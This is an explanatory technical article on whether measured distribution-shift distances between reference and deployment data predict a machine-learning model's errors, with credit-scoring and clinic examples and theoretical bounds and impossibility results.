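# When a Measured Distribution Shift Predicts Model Errors

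## What a shift distance measures and what it is asked to predict

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to build and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A model's test score carries over to the new data only if the new data resembles the old in the ways that affect the model's errors. The direct check is to label some of the new data and count the mistakes. When labels come late or cost too much, many teams instead measure how far the new inputs lie from the old ones and treat a large distance as a warning of errors.

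A lender uses a classifier to sort loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, but finds out who defaulted only after the loans have run for a while. *The Credit Scoring Problem* gives 12 months as a common choice for the performance window, the period over which a lender observes the outcome. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months. Meanwhile, the economy changes, the lender advertises to new customers, and applications keep arriving. The staff want to know whether the classifier still works. They cannot yet count its mistakes on this year's applicants, but they can compare this year's applications with the ones they tested it on.

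American bank supervisors give little detail on how to do this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the new guidance keeps ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as core parts of validation but drops the detailed discussion of early-warning metrics.

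The lender's old applications, with their outcomes, are its reference data, and it knows the model's error on them. The new applications, which don't have outcomes yet, are the deployment data. A shift distance is a number that measures how much the deployment inputs differ from the reference inputs. The lender can compute it without labels.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Let $X$ stand for the inputs (an applicant's income, debts, job) and $Y$ for the label (default or repayment). Their joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ equals $P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is how common each input is and $P(Y\mid X)$ is how likely each label is for a given input. It also equals $P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, where $P(Y)$ is how common each label is and $P(X\mid Y)$ is how likely each input is for a given label.

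Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs but are labeled by the same rule. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms remain the same. Conditional shift, which many authors call concept shift or concept drift, is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. The chapter's example is soft drinks, because the same drink has different names in different regions of the United States.

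These categories overlap and can be hard to distinguish from inputs alone. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and that 80% of flu patients and 20% of the others cough. Then 26% of all patients cough, and 31% of the coughers have flu. If flu spreads to half the patients and the symptoms stay the same, half the patients cough and 80% of the coughers have flu. This is pure label shift, yet $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed substantially. Covariate shift could also raise the share of coughers to 50%, for instance if a neighbouring practice started referring its coughing patients. In that case, 31% of coughers would still have flu, but only about 17% of all patients would. Until test results arrive, the clinic's records of coughs are the same in both cases. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data without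 deployment labels cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Inputs alone also cannot determine a model's error.

The same difficulty arises in credit scoring. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. The wage example probably belongs partly to both classes. If prices rise along with wages, a given income no longer implies the same ability to repay, so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes too.

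Solozobov isolated the conditional part of the shift using 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. He changed how the outcome depended on the features but left the features alone, and the readings of four label-free monitors did not change at all in any time window. This had to happen because none of the monitors uses labels, so the lender's staff would see no sign of the shift in them.

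### How to compute the distance

$P$ is the distribution of the reference inputs, and $Q$ is the distribution of the deployment inputs. Five measures recur in research and monitoring software. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such measures for language data, gives formulas for all of them except the Mahalanobis distance.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

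$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is the average information, in bits, that one data point carries about which distribution it came from. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two data points are. With $x,x'$ drawn from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$,

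$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

The result is large when points resemble their own sample more than they resemble the other one.

The Wasserstein distance treats the distributions as two piles of earth:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all the ways of pairing the mass of $P$ with the mass of $Q$, and $W$ is the smallest average distance that the mass must move to turn $P$ into $Q$.

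The Mahalanobis distance uses only the two means, $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the reference data:

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_Q-\mu_P)}$$

$D$ is the gap between the reference and deployment means, measured in units of the reference data's spread and adjusted for correlated features. If the deployment data become more spread out but their mean does not change, $D$ stays at zero.

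The last method is to train a classifier to separate the samples. An engineer labels every reference point 0 and every deployment point 1, trains on half of the pooled data, and measures the accuracy $a$ on the other half. With samples of equal size, 50% means that the classifier found no difference. Kashyap and colleagues rescale the classifier's error rate $\epsilon=1-a$ into what they call the proxy A-distance:

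$$\mathrm{PAD}=1-2\epsilon=2a-1$$

It runs from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing, to 1, when it separates the samples perfectly.

These numbers are on different scales. The values below are for two normal distributions with the same spread whose means differ by 0.01 or 1 standard deviation.

| Measure | Means 0.01 apart | Means 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.000018 | 0.16 |
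| MMD (Gaussian kernel of width 1) | 0.0044 | 0.42 |
| Wasserstein distance (standard deviations) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.01 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50.2% | 69.1% |

A threshold of 0.1 means something quite different for Jensen-Shannon divergence than for Wasserstein distance. Banks often use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which sorts a variable into bins and sums $(q_i-p_i)\ln(q_i/p_i)$ over the bin shares $p_i$ and $q_i$. The industry's rule of thumb is that a PSI above 0.2 marks a significant shift. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that this rule has no known error rates.

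These results also depend on which features go into the formula. The lender can use raw inputs, but then even the units matter. The Wasserstein distance between two income distributions is a thousand times larger in dollars than in thousands of dollars. For text or images, engineers more often use embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes from each input. Kashyap and colleagues computed some of their measures on word frequencies and others on embeddings. The lender can also use the model's own output, such as its probability of default for each applicant. Two models that process the same applications will then have different shift distances.

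Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several such representations of images, from raw pixels to a classifier's output probabilities. They note that any compression maps many inputs to the same point, so inputs can shift while their compressed versions do not. This insensitivity can be useful. *Distribution Shift*, in the documentation of the data-testing library DataEval, describes a change of lighting that alters every pixel but leaves the classifier as confident as before. A distance on pixels detects the change, but a distance on the classifier's uncertainty does not. The drawback, according to the same page, is that a measure of uncertainty also misses inputs that the model gets wrong with full confidence.

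### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

Monitoring software often reports a p-value instead of a distance, or alongside it. The p-value comes from a two-sample test and is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. It depends on both the size of the shift and the amount of data, so with enough data even a tiny shift can produce a very small p-value.

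Suppose the mean of one feature moves by $d=0.01$ standard deviations. With $n$ points in each sample, the standard error of the difference between the means is $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations, so the test statistic is on average about

$$z=\frac{d}{\sqrt{2/n}}=d\sqrt{n/2}$$

With 1,000 points per sample, $z$ is about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from noise. With 1,000,000, it is about 7, which gives a p-value near one in a trillion. The shift is the same in both cases, and it is so small that even the best possible classifier would assign only 50.2% of points to the correct sample.

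Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, tracked three sales-forecasting models in use at IBM during March 2022. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. With 332,000 points per sample, any KS distance above 0.0033 is significant at the 5% level; with 13.5 million points, the threshold is 0.0005. On one day the KS distance for a model's predictions was 0.065, roughly what a normal distribution gives when its mean moves by 0.16 standard deviations, and the p-value was below $10^{-16}$. Every KS test in the study was highly significant, but the forecast errors stayed flat. Because the errors never got worse, the study is a poor test of whether distance predicts error, as Eck and colleagues recognise.

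Benchmarks can also contain a detectable shift that appears harmless. Rabanser and colleagues compared the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found that the sixes differed ($p = 2.7\times10^{-10}$), with those in the training set leaning slightly to the right. Their check for harm classed the difference as harmless.

One remedy is to make the test less sensitive. DataEval limits the effective sample size in one of its tests to 75, however large the batch, so that only a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations or more triggers a detection. Another remedy is to report the distance itself, but an estimated distance also has sampling noise. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), which simulates drift for a classifier in mental health, the monitor took the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence among 22 features and raised an alert when it exceeded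 0.1. Sampling noise alone sometimes pushed the divergence past this threshold, so alerts appeared before any drift had begun. After drift began, the alerts did not follow its true size.

### The error gap, and benign and harmful shifts

What the lender cares about is a different quantity. The error gap of a model $f$ is its error on deployment data minus its error on reference data:

$$\Delta(f)=R_{\text{dep}}(f)-R_{\text{ref}}(f)$$

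The gap, unlike a distance, can be negative. For example, the credit model might be wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If the reference data contain equal numbers of each, the error is 12.5%. With nothing else changed, a move to 80% salaried applicants lowers the error to 8%, a gap of −4.5 percentage points, while a move to 80% self-employed applicants raises it to 17%, a gap of +4.5 points. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new mixes is the same in both cases.

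The people who run the model decide whether a given gap matters. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) express this decision as a tolerance $\varepsilon\ge 0$. A shift is harmful if $\Delta(f)>\varepsilon$ and benign otherwise, including whenever the model improves. With a tolerance of 2 points, the lender's move towards self-employed applicants is harmful and the move towards salaried ones is benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance, which might, for example, let an error rate grow by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%.

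A large shift can be benign. In one of their illustrations, the two classes form round clusters with centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of class 1 drops from 70% to 30%. A boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so the overall error is the same whatever the mix.

Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on the period over which error is averaged and on the kind of error. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply the tolerance to the average error since deployment began. If error holds steady for eleven months and then rises 12 points in the twelfth, the average rises by only 1 point, which is within a tolerance of 2 points. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes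 credit models that still rank applicants in nearly the right order after their default probabilities have drifted. A lender that only ranks applicants loses little from such a shift, but one that sets interest rates from the probabilities will misprice its loans.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that a shift distance predicts errors can mean that the lender can use it to detect whether the error has risen by more than the tolerance. The distance then serves as an alarm, and it is natural to judge it by its false alarms and misses. The lender needs a cut-off on the distance that corresponds to the tolerance on the error gap, and none of the formulas above gives one. Zhang and colleagues note that methods offering guarantees for this task without any deployment labels rely on hard-to-validate assumptions about the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match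 real frequencies.

A more ambitious claim is that the lender can use the distance to predict how large the gap in error is. For example, a divergence of 0.16 bits might mean that the error rate is 3 percentage points higher. This requires fitting a conversion from distance to error on past shifts with known outcomes, and the conversion has to hold for the next shift. The right measure of accuracy is the typical difference between the predicted and actual gap, in percentage points.

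The third claim is that the distance ranks shifted datasets by their error gaps. A lender with ten regional branches and the budget to collect early outcomes in two of them needs to know only which two probably have the largest gaps. Rank correlation between distance and error gap measures how well the distance does this. Kashyap and colleagues correlated 12 measures with the performance drops of language models across 130 pairs of domains. They describe the goal as predicting the drop, but their evidence bears mainly on ranking.

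A distance can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose four branches have distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and error gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 points. The distances rank the gaps perfectly, but with a tolerance of 2 points every shift is benign, so any alarm based on the distances is false. Suppose instead that the gaps are 0, 0, 9 and 6 points. A cut-off at 0.25 now separates harmful shifts from benign ones without a mistake, but a lender that used the distances to find the worst branch would pick the fourth instead of the third.

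## What theory allows unlabelled data to say about error

Whether a distance can be used for any of these purposes depends on where a shift moves the data and where the model makes mistakes. Under covariate shift, a short calculation connects the two.

### The error gap under covariate shift

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the shares of the reference and deployment data at input $x$, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the model is wrong on that input. This probability depends on the model's prediction and on $P(Y\mid X=x)$. Covariate shift changes neither, so the same $e(x)$ applies to both datasets. The model's error is $\sum_x p(x)e(x)$ on the reference data and $\sum_x q(x)e(x)$ on the deployment data, and subtracting one from the other gives

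$$\Delta(f)=\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,e(x)$$

A shift distance summarises the differences $q(x)-p(x)$ and leaves out $e(x)$. The easiest distance to compare with the gap is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |q(x)-p(x)|,$$

which is the share of the data that has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. It also equals $2a-1$, the proxy A-distance of the previous section, if $a$ is the accuracy of the best possible classifier for telling the two samples apart.

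Total variation distance bounds the gap $\Delta(f)$. In the worst case, all the probability mass that moves goes from inputs the model always gets right to inputs it always gets wrong, so $\Delta(f)\le \mathrm{TV}$. The reverse movement gives $\Delta(f)\ge-\mathrm{TV}$. If the model's error rate on every input lies between $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$, the bound tightens to $|\Delta(f)|\le(e_{\max}-e_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}$.

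Under covariate shift, then, a tiny total variation distance guarantees that no model's error can rise by much. For two normal distributions whose means lie 0.01 standard deviations apart, the distance is 0.004, so error can rise by at most 0.4 percentage points. This guarantee is hard to use in practice, because even if a trained classifier fails to separate the samples, a better one might succeed, and the true distance could be larger.

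A large distance does not guarantee that the model will make more errors. Suppose the lender's applicants fall into three groups, where A has long credit histories, B has short ones and C has none. The model is wrong for 2% of applicants in each of A and B, and for 60% in C.

| Case | Shares of A, B, C | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 4.9% |
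| Applicants shift from A to B | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 4.9% |
| Applicants shift from A to C | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 10.7% |
| Labels in A reverse | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% |

In the shift from A to B, half of the applicants change groups, but the overall error rate stays the same because the model does equally well on both groups. The shift from A to C moves only a tenth of the applicants, but their error rate rises from 2% to 60%. This adds $0.10\times0.58$, or 5.8 percentage points, to the overall error rate, which is the most that a covariate shift of this size could add here.

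The last case is a conditional shift. The applicants look the same as before, but those in A who would have repaid now default, and the other way round. The model is now wrong about 98% of A, and no distance between inputs moves at all. To cover such cases the formula needs a second term:

$$\Delta(f)=\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,e_{\text{ref}}(x)+\sum_x q(x)\,\big(e_{\text{dep}}(x)-e_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

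The lender could estimate the first term from labelled reference data and unlabelled deployment data. Estimating the second term requires deployment labels, and in the last row of the table that term makes up the entire 57.6-point gap.

A rearrangement of the covariate-shift formula shows when a distance would track error. Let $r(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, which requires that every deployment input could also occur in the reference data. The average of $r$ over the reference data is 1, so the gap is the covariance of $r$ and $e$:

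$$\Delta(f)=\rho\;\sigma(r)\;\sigma(e)$$

Here $\sigma(r)$ and $\sigma(e)$ are standard deviations over the reference data, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $r$ and $e$. The square of $\sigma(r)$ is the chi-squared divergence, another common shift distance. The factor $\sigma(e)$ measures how unevenly the model's errors are spread, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the shift adds weight to inputs on which the model does badly. In the example, $\sigma(e)$ is 0.126. The shift from A to B has $\sigma(r)=1.06$ and $\rho=0$, while the shift from A to C has $\sigma(r)=0.47$ and $\rho=0.99$. Over a collection of shifts, $\sigma(r)$ is roughly proportional to the gap only if $\rho\,\sigma(e)$ stays roughly constant, which is not mathematically guaranteed.

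### The mistake region

When every input has exactly one correct label, $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The inputs with $e(x)=1$ form the mistake region $M$, and the formula shrinks to

$$\Delta(f)=Q(M)-P(M)$$

A distribution shift changes a model's error only by moving probability mass into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Any amount of data can move within that region, or outside it, without changing the error.

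Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove a more general lemma as part of their case for a monitor aimed at harmful shifts. Their mistake region contains the pairs $(x,y)$ of input and label on which the model is wrong, so the result needs no assumption of covariate shift. When the labels in A reverse, for example, the gap is exactly the 57.6% of the mass that moves from correct pairs to incorrect ones, but measuring that movement requires labels.

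Nguyen and colleagues use the lemma to bound the size of the gap by twice the total variation distance. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the probability mass gained in some regions equals the mass lost in others. Tian's university lecture slides, *Lecture 2* (2024), give a related error bound with a single total variation term.

Even an extreme distance between the reference and deployment data does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls, or by how much. Nguyen and colleagues study prior-fitted networks, models for tabular data that take a labelled dataset as part of their input and make predictions without further training. In an idealised version of these networks, all inputs sufficiently far from the reference data receive the same prediction, so accuracy equals the frequency of the predicted label in the deployment data. On a dataset of forest types, that label is rare after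 the shift, and accuracy falls. On a census dataset, where the task is to predict high incomes, the shift is towards women, fewer of whom have high incomes in these data, so always predicting "low income" does well. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as the limit of a trend, since typical benchmark shifts are much less extreme.

### An upper bound on the error

The best-known theorem that connects distance to error comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a task with two labels and a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Someone draws $m$ unlabelled points from the reference distribution and $m$ from the deployment distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

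$$R_{\text{dep}}(h)\;\le\;R_{\text{ref}}(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\lambda$$

The first term on the right, $R_{\text{ref}}(h)$, is the classifier's error on reference data. The second is half of a distance that depends on the class of classifiers:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|P_{\text{dep}}\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big]-P_{\text{ref}}\big[h(x)\ne h'(x)\big]\Big|$$

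The distance is based on the pair of classifiers from the class whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two datasets. The hat in the bound marks an estimate from the two samples. Ben-David and colleagues prefer this distance to total variation because total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it also responds to changes that make no difference to any classifier in the class.

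The square root allows for sampling error. It grows with $v$, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is; linear classifiers on nine features have $v=10$. For these classifiers, with $\delta=0.05$, the term adds 20 percentage points to the bound when each sample has 100,000 points, and 7 when each has a million.

The last term is the joint error, $\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[R_{\text{ref}}(h)+R_{\text{dep}}(h)]$, which is the smallest sum of errors on the two datasets that any single classifier in the class achieves. A large $\lambda$ means no classifier in the class does well on both.

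The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves this minimum. On deployment data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on deployment data exceeds the rate on reference data by at most half the distance. On reference data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

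An upper bound of this kind has to hold for every classifier in the class and for the most damaging arrangement of the data, so a high bound is compatible with any lower error, including an improvement, and does not forecast the actual error. The lender's example shows how far the bound can be from the actual error. Suppose the class contains all eight ways of assigning one of two labels to each of the three groups, and the lender knows the group shares exactly, so the sampling term disappears. Half the distance then equals the total variation distance.

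| Case | Reference error | Half the distance | Joint error $\lambda$ | Upper bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from A to B | 4.9% | 50% | 7.8% | 62.7% | 4.9% |
| Shift from A to C | 4.9% | 10% | 11.6% | 26.5% | 10.7% |
| Labels in A reverse | 4.9% | 0% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.5% |

The bound holds in all three rows, but the lender can compute only the reference error and the distance. Their sums are 54.9%, 14.9% and 4.9%, which put the rows in exactly the wrong order. In the last row, nearly the whole bound comes from $\lambda$, which the lender can't compute without deployment labels because it includes an error on deployment data.

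Anyone using the bound therefore has to use knowledge of the subject to judge whether $\lambda$ is small. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one user's email and applied to another's. People mostly agree on what spam is, so one good filter for both users probably exists. A lender entering a recession has much less reason to expect one rule to work both before and during the recession.

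Many methods train a neural network so that its embeddings of reference and deployment inputs have similar distributions, but even a perfect match does not guarantee low error on the deployment data. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the embedding distributions match and the reference error is small, yet the network fails on the deployment data. In this example, the distribution of features within each class has changed.

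### Two worlds with the same inputs

A tighter bound could not make up for the missing labels, as the clinic example illustrates. The share of coughing patients there could have risen from 26% to 50% because flu spread or because a neighbouring practice referred its coughing patients. The clinic could use a model that diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs, or one that never diagnoses flu.

| Model | Reference error | Error if flu has spread | Error if referrals have risen |
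|---|---|---|---|
| Flu in every cougher | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Never flu | 10% | 50% | 17% |

Each model makes the same predictions in both worlds, and every shift distance is the same (the total variation distance is 0.24), as is any other number the staff can compute without new diagnoses. For the first model, an error estimate of 20% is right in one world and 16 points too low in the other. The safest single guess, 28%, is 8 points off in both. The model that should worry the staff also differs between the two worlds.

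Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general limit on estimating error without deployment labels. Even an analyst who knows the full reference distribution, labels included, and the exact distribution of deployment inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's deployment error only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P(Y\mid X)$ in deployment.

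The proof takes any two different versions of $P(Y\mid X)$ that both fit what the analyst knows. It then constructs a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first version makes label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first makes it less likely. This classifier's error is strictly higher under the first version, and the analyst cannot tell which version is true. Any method of estimating error from unlabelled data therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its users state one.

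Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a continuous version of the clinic example, in which the inputs come from two bell curves and the shift could be either a covariate shift or a label shift. Their claim that the two possible errors differ for every classifier, always in the same direction, is too strong and results from a sign error in their algebra. In the clinic example, the two errors differ in one direction for one model and in the opposite direction for the other. The impossibility result still holds, because it needs only one classifier whose errors differ.

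*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift can help little in estimating error from unlabelled data, even though the assumption fixes $P(Y\mid X)$ wherever reference data exist. The paper's example, with numbers added here, has 1,000 points on a line. The reference data are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the deployment data are the even-numbered points, all with label 1. The classifiers are thresholds, which give label 1 to everything left of a cut-off and 0 to the rest.

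Each point always has the same label, so this is a covariate shift. Two thresholds disagree on a stretch of neighbouring points. Any such stretch contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so half the distance in the bound is only 0.002. A threshold that makes no mistakes on the reference data labels every point 0 and is wrong on all of the deployment data. The joint error $\lambda$ is 1, and it is again the term that nobody can compute from the available data.

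The two datasets here have no points in common, but the impossibility paper notes that giving the missing points a tiny weight would remove this objection without changing the outcome. It also argues that this lack of overlap is common in practice. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, as with photographs or detailed loan applications, the same input rarely appears in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then compatible with covariate shift. Assuming covariate shift is useful only if there is also some reason to think that similar inputs have similar labels.

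The paper's theorems are about learning a classifier for the deployment data, not estimating the error of an existing one. They show that no algorithm without deployment labels is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small distance, or only covariate shift and a small joint error. Even under stronger assumptions, the task can be impractical. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Unlabelled data still help, because most of those examples can be unlabelled.

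### What stronger assumptions make possible

If covariate shift holds and the reference data cover the deployment data, the lender can estimate the error directly, without a distance, by importance weighting. This method counts each labelled reference example $q(x)/p(x)$ times, so that the reference data have the same mix of inputs as the deployment data. For the shift from A to C, the weights are 0.83, 1 and 3. The weighted error is $0.83\times0.012+1\times0.007+3\times0.030=0.107$, which matches the true error of 10.7%.

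The estimate depends on the quality of the weights and of the labelled examples they are applied to. Among 100 labelled applicants, about five belong to group C, and they contribute most of the 10.7%. Applicants of a kind that never occurs in the reference data have no weight. If they make up 8% of the new applications, the overall error is uncertain by 8 points even if the covariate shift assumption holds. If the assumption is false, the result doesn't show it. When the labels in A reverse, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is still 4.9%.

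Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the input. The clinic first estimates how common flu has become. Given the known rates of coughing, the share $\pi$ with flu must satisfy $0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.5$, so $\pi=0.5$. The first model misclassifies 20% of each group, so its error is 20%. Importance weighting under covariate shift gives 36% from the same records. Each answer is exact if its assumption holds, but choosing between the assumptions requires information from outside the data. Inputs can sometimes rule out label shift, though. If 90% of the patients coughed, no mixture of flu patients and others could produce that rate.

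Garg and colleagues describe both kinds of weighting and extend them to cases where the assumption holds only for a summary of the input that contains everything relevant to the label. Ben-David and colleagues, in the impossibility paper, warn against retraining a model on weighted examples without such assumptions. They find pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but where this retraining greatly helps one task and badly harms the other.

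With a complete mathematical model of the data, theory can even show whether a shift raises or lowers error. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) assume that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution and that the target is a linear function of them plus noise. They compute the exact error of a simple neural network with a fixed, random first layer, in the limit of many examples, many features and a wide network.

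In this setting, a shift's effect on error depends on how much the deployment data vary along each direction in which the reference data vary. This gives a partial order on shifts, in which only some pairs can be ranked by difficulty. When the order applies and the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged, the order determines whether the error rises or falls. A symmetric distance could not determine this, because it is the same for a shift and its reverse. The result requires assumptions that few real datasets meet.

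### Learners that may refuse to certify

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, set a weaker goal than estimating error under every shift. Their learner receives labelled reference data and unlabelled deployment data, then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability. Soundness requires that whenever it accepts, the classifier's deployment error is at most a chosen level $\epsilon$. Completeness requires that it accepts whenever the reference and deployment inputs have the same distribution. Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

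The basic version assumes that the same unknown rule, from a known class, labels both datasets. This rules out a reversal of labels like the one in group A, but the learner needs no assumption about the deployment inputs.

One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of features. It rejects if any moment up to degree $k$ differs noticeably between the deployment inputs and the reference distribution. Otherwise it fits the best polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled data and classifies by the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on both datasets when enough moments match. A polynomial that fits the reference labels well must therefore also fit well on the deployment data, if two polynomials can closely enclose the true rule from above and below.

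The Mahalanobis distance compares only moments of degree one, whereas a check up to degree four on 100 features involves about 4.6 million moments.

A second algorithm comes closer to the idea of a mistake region. Suppose the true rule is a halfspace, which splits the inputs with a flat boundary, here one through the origin. The labelled data determine the boundary's position up to a small uncertainty. Only inputs in the narrow zone between the possible boundaries can receive a wrong label, so the learner counts the deployment inputs in that zone. It accepts even a large shift elsewhere.

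When a halfspace's boundary can lie anywhere, this check alone can require exponentially many samples in the number of features. Klivans and colleagues therefore combine it with low-degree moments. For $d$ features with a standard normal reference distribution, the combined method takes time $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$, while using moments alone takes at least about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$. At $\epsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants, the exponent is about 3 for the combined method and 400 for moments alone.

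Some classes have no efficient method of this kind. For convex sets under a normal reference distribution, learning without a shift takes time roughly exponential in $\sqrt d$, but certification under shift takes time exponential in $d$.

Three features of this framework limit how a lender could use it. The certificate covers only the classifier that the algorithm trains, not an arbitrary model already in use. The efficient algorithms also need a reference distribution with a convenient mathematical form. Finally, completeness guarantees acceptance only when nothing has changed, so the moment test may reject a benign shift, and a rejection is not evidence of harm.

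When no rule in the class fits both datasets perfectly, the joint error $\lambda$ also reappears in the guarantee, which becomes a constant multiple of $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduces the other terms in the guarantee. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier $h$ is

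$$\mathrm{SMAE}(\mathcal{H},h)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\Big(P_{\text{dep}}\big[h(x)\ne f(x)\big]-P_{\text{ref}}\big[y\ne f(x)\big]\Big)$$

This quantity is small when $h$ mostly agrees, on the deployment inputs, with every rival $f$ that has low error on the reference data. A rival with a reference error of 3% can then disagree with $h$ on at most slightly more than 3% of the deployment inputs. The lender has the data for both parts of the formula, so it can train a classifier to make this quantity small.

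The link to the deployment error takes two steps. Let $f^*$ be the classifier with the smallest joint error. The deployment error of $h$ is at most the deployment error of $f^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $f^*$ disagree there. By definition, this rate is at most the reference error of $f^*$ plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The two errors of $f^*$ add up to $\lambda$, and therefore

$$R_{\text{dep}}(h)\le \mathrm{SMAE}(\mathcal{H},h)+\lambda$$

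The improvement is clearest when nothing has shifted. If the best classifier in the class has an error of 5%, then $\lambda$ is 10%, and the new benchmark allows a certified error of 10% plus $\epsilon$, compared with 15% plus $\epsilon$ under the earlier definition of testable learning. The bound for the lender's existing model falls only slightly, from 62.7% to 60.3% for the shift from A to B and from 26.5% to 24.1% for the shift from A to C. It stays at 70.3% when the labels in A reverse.

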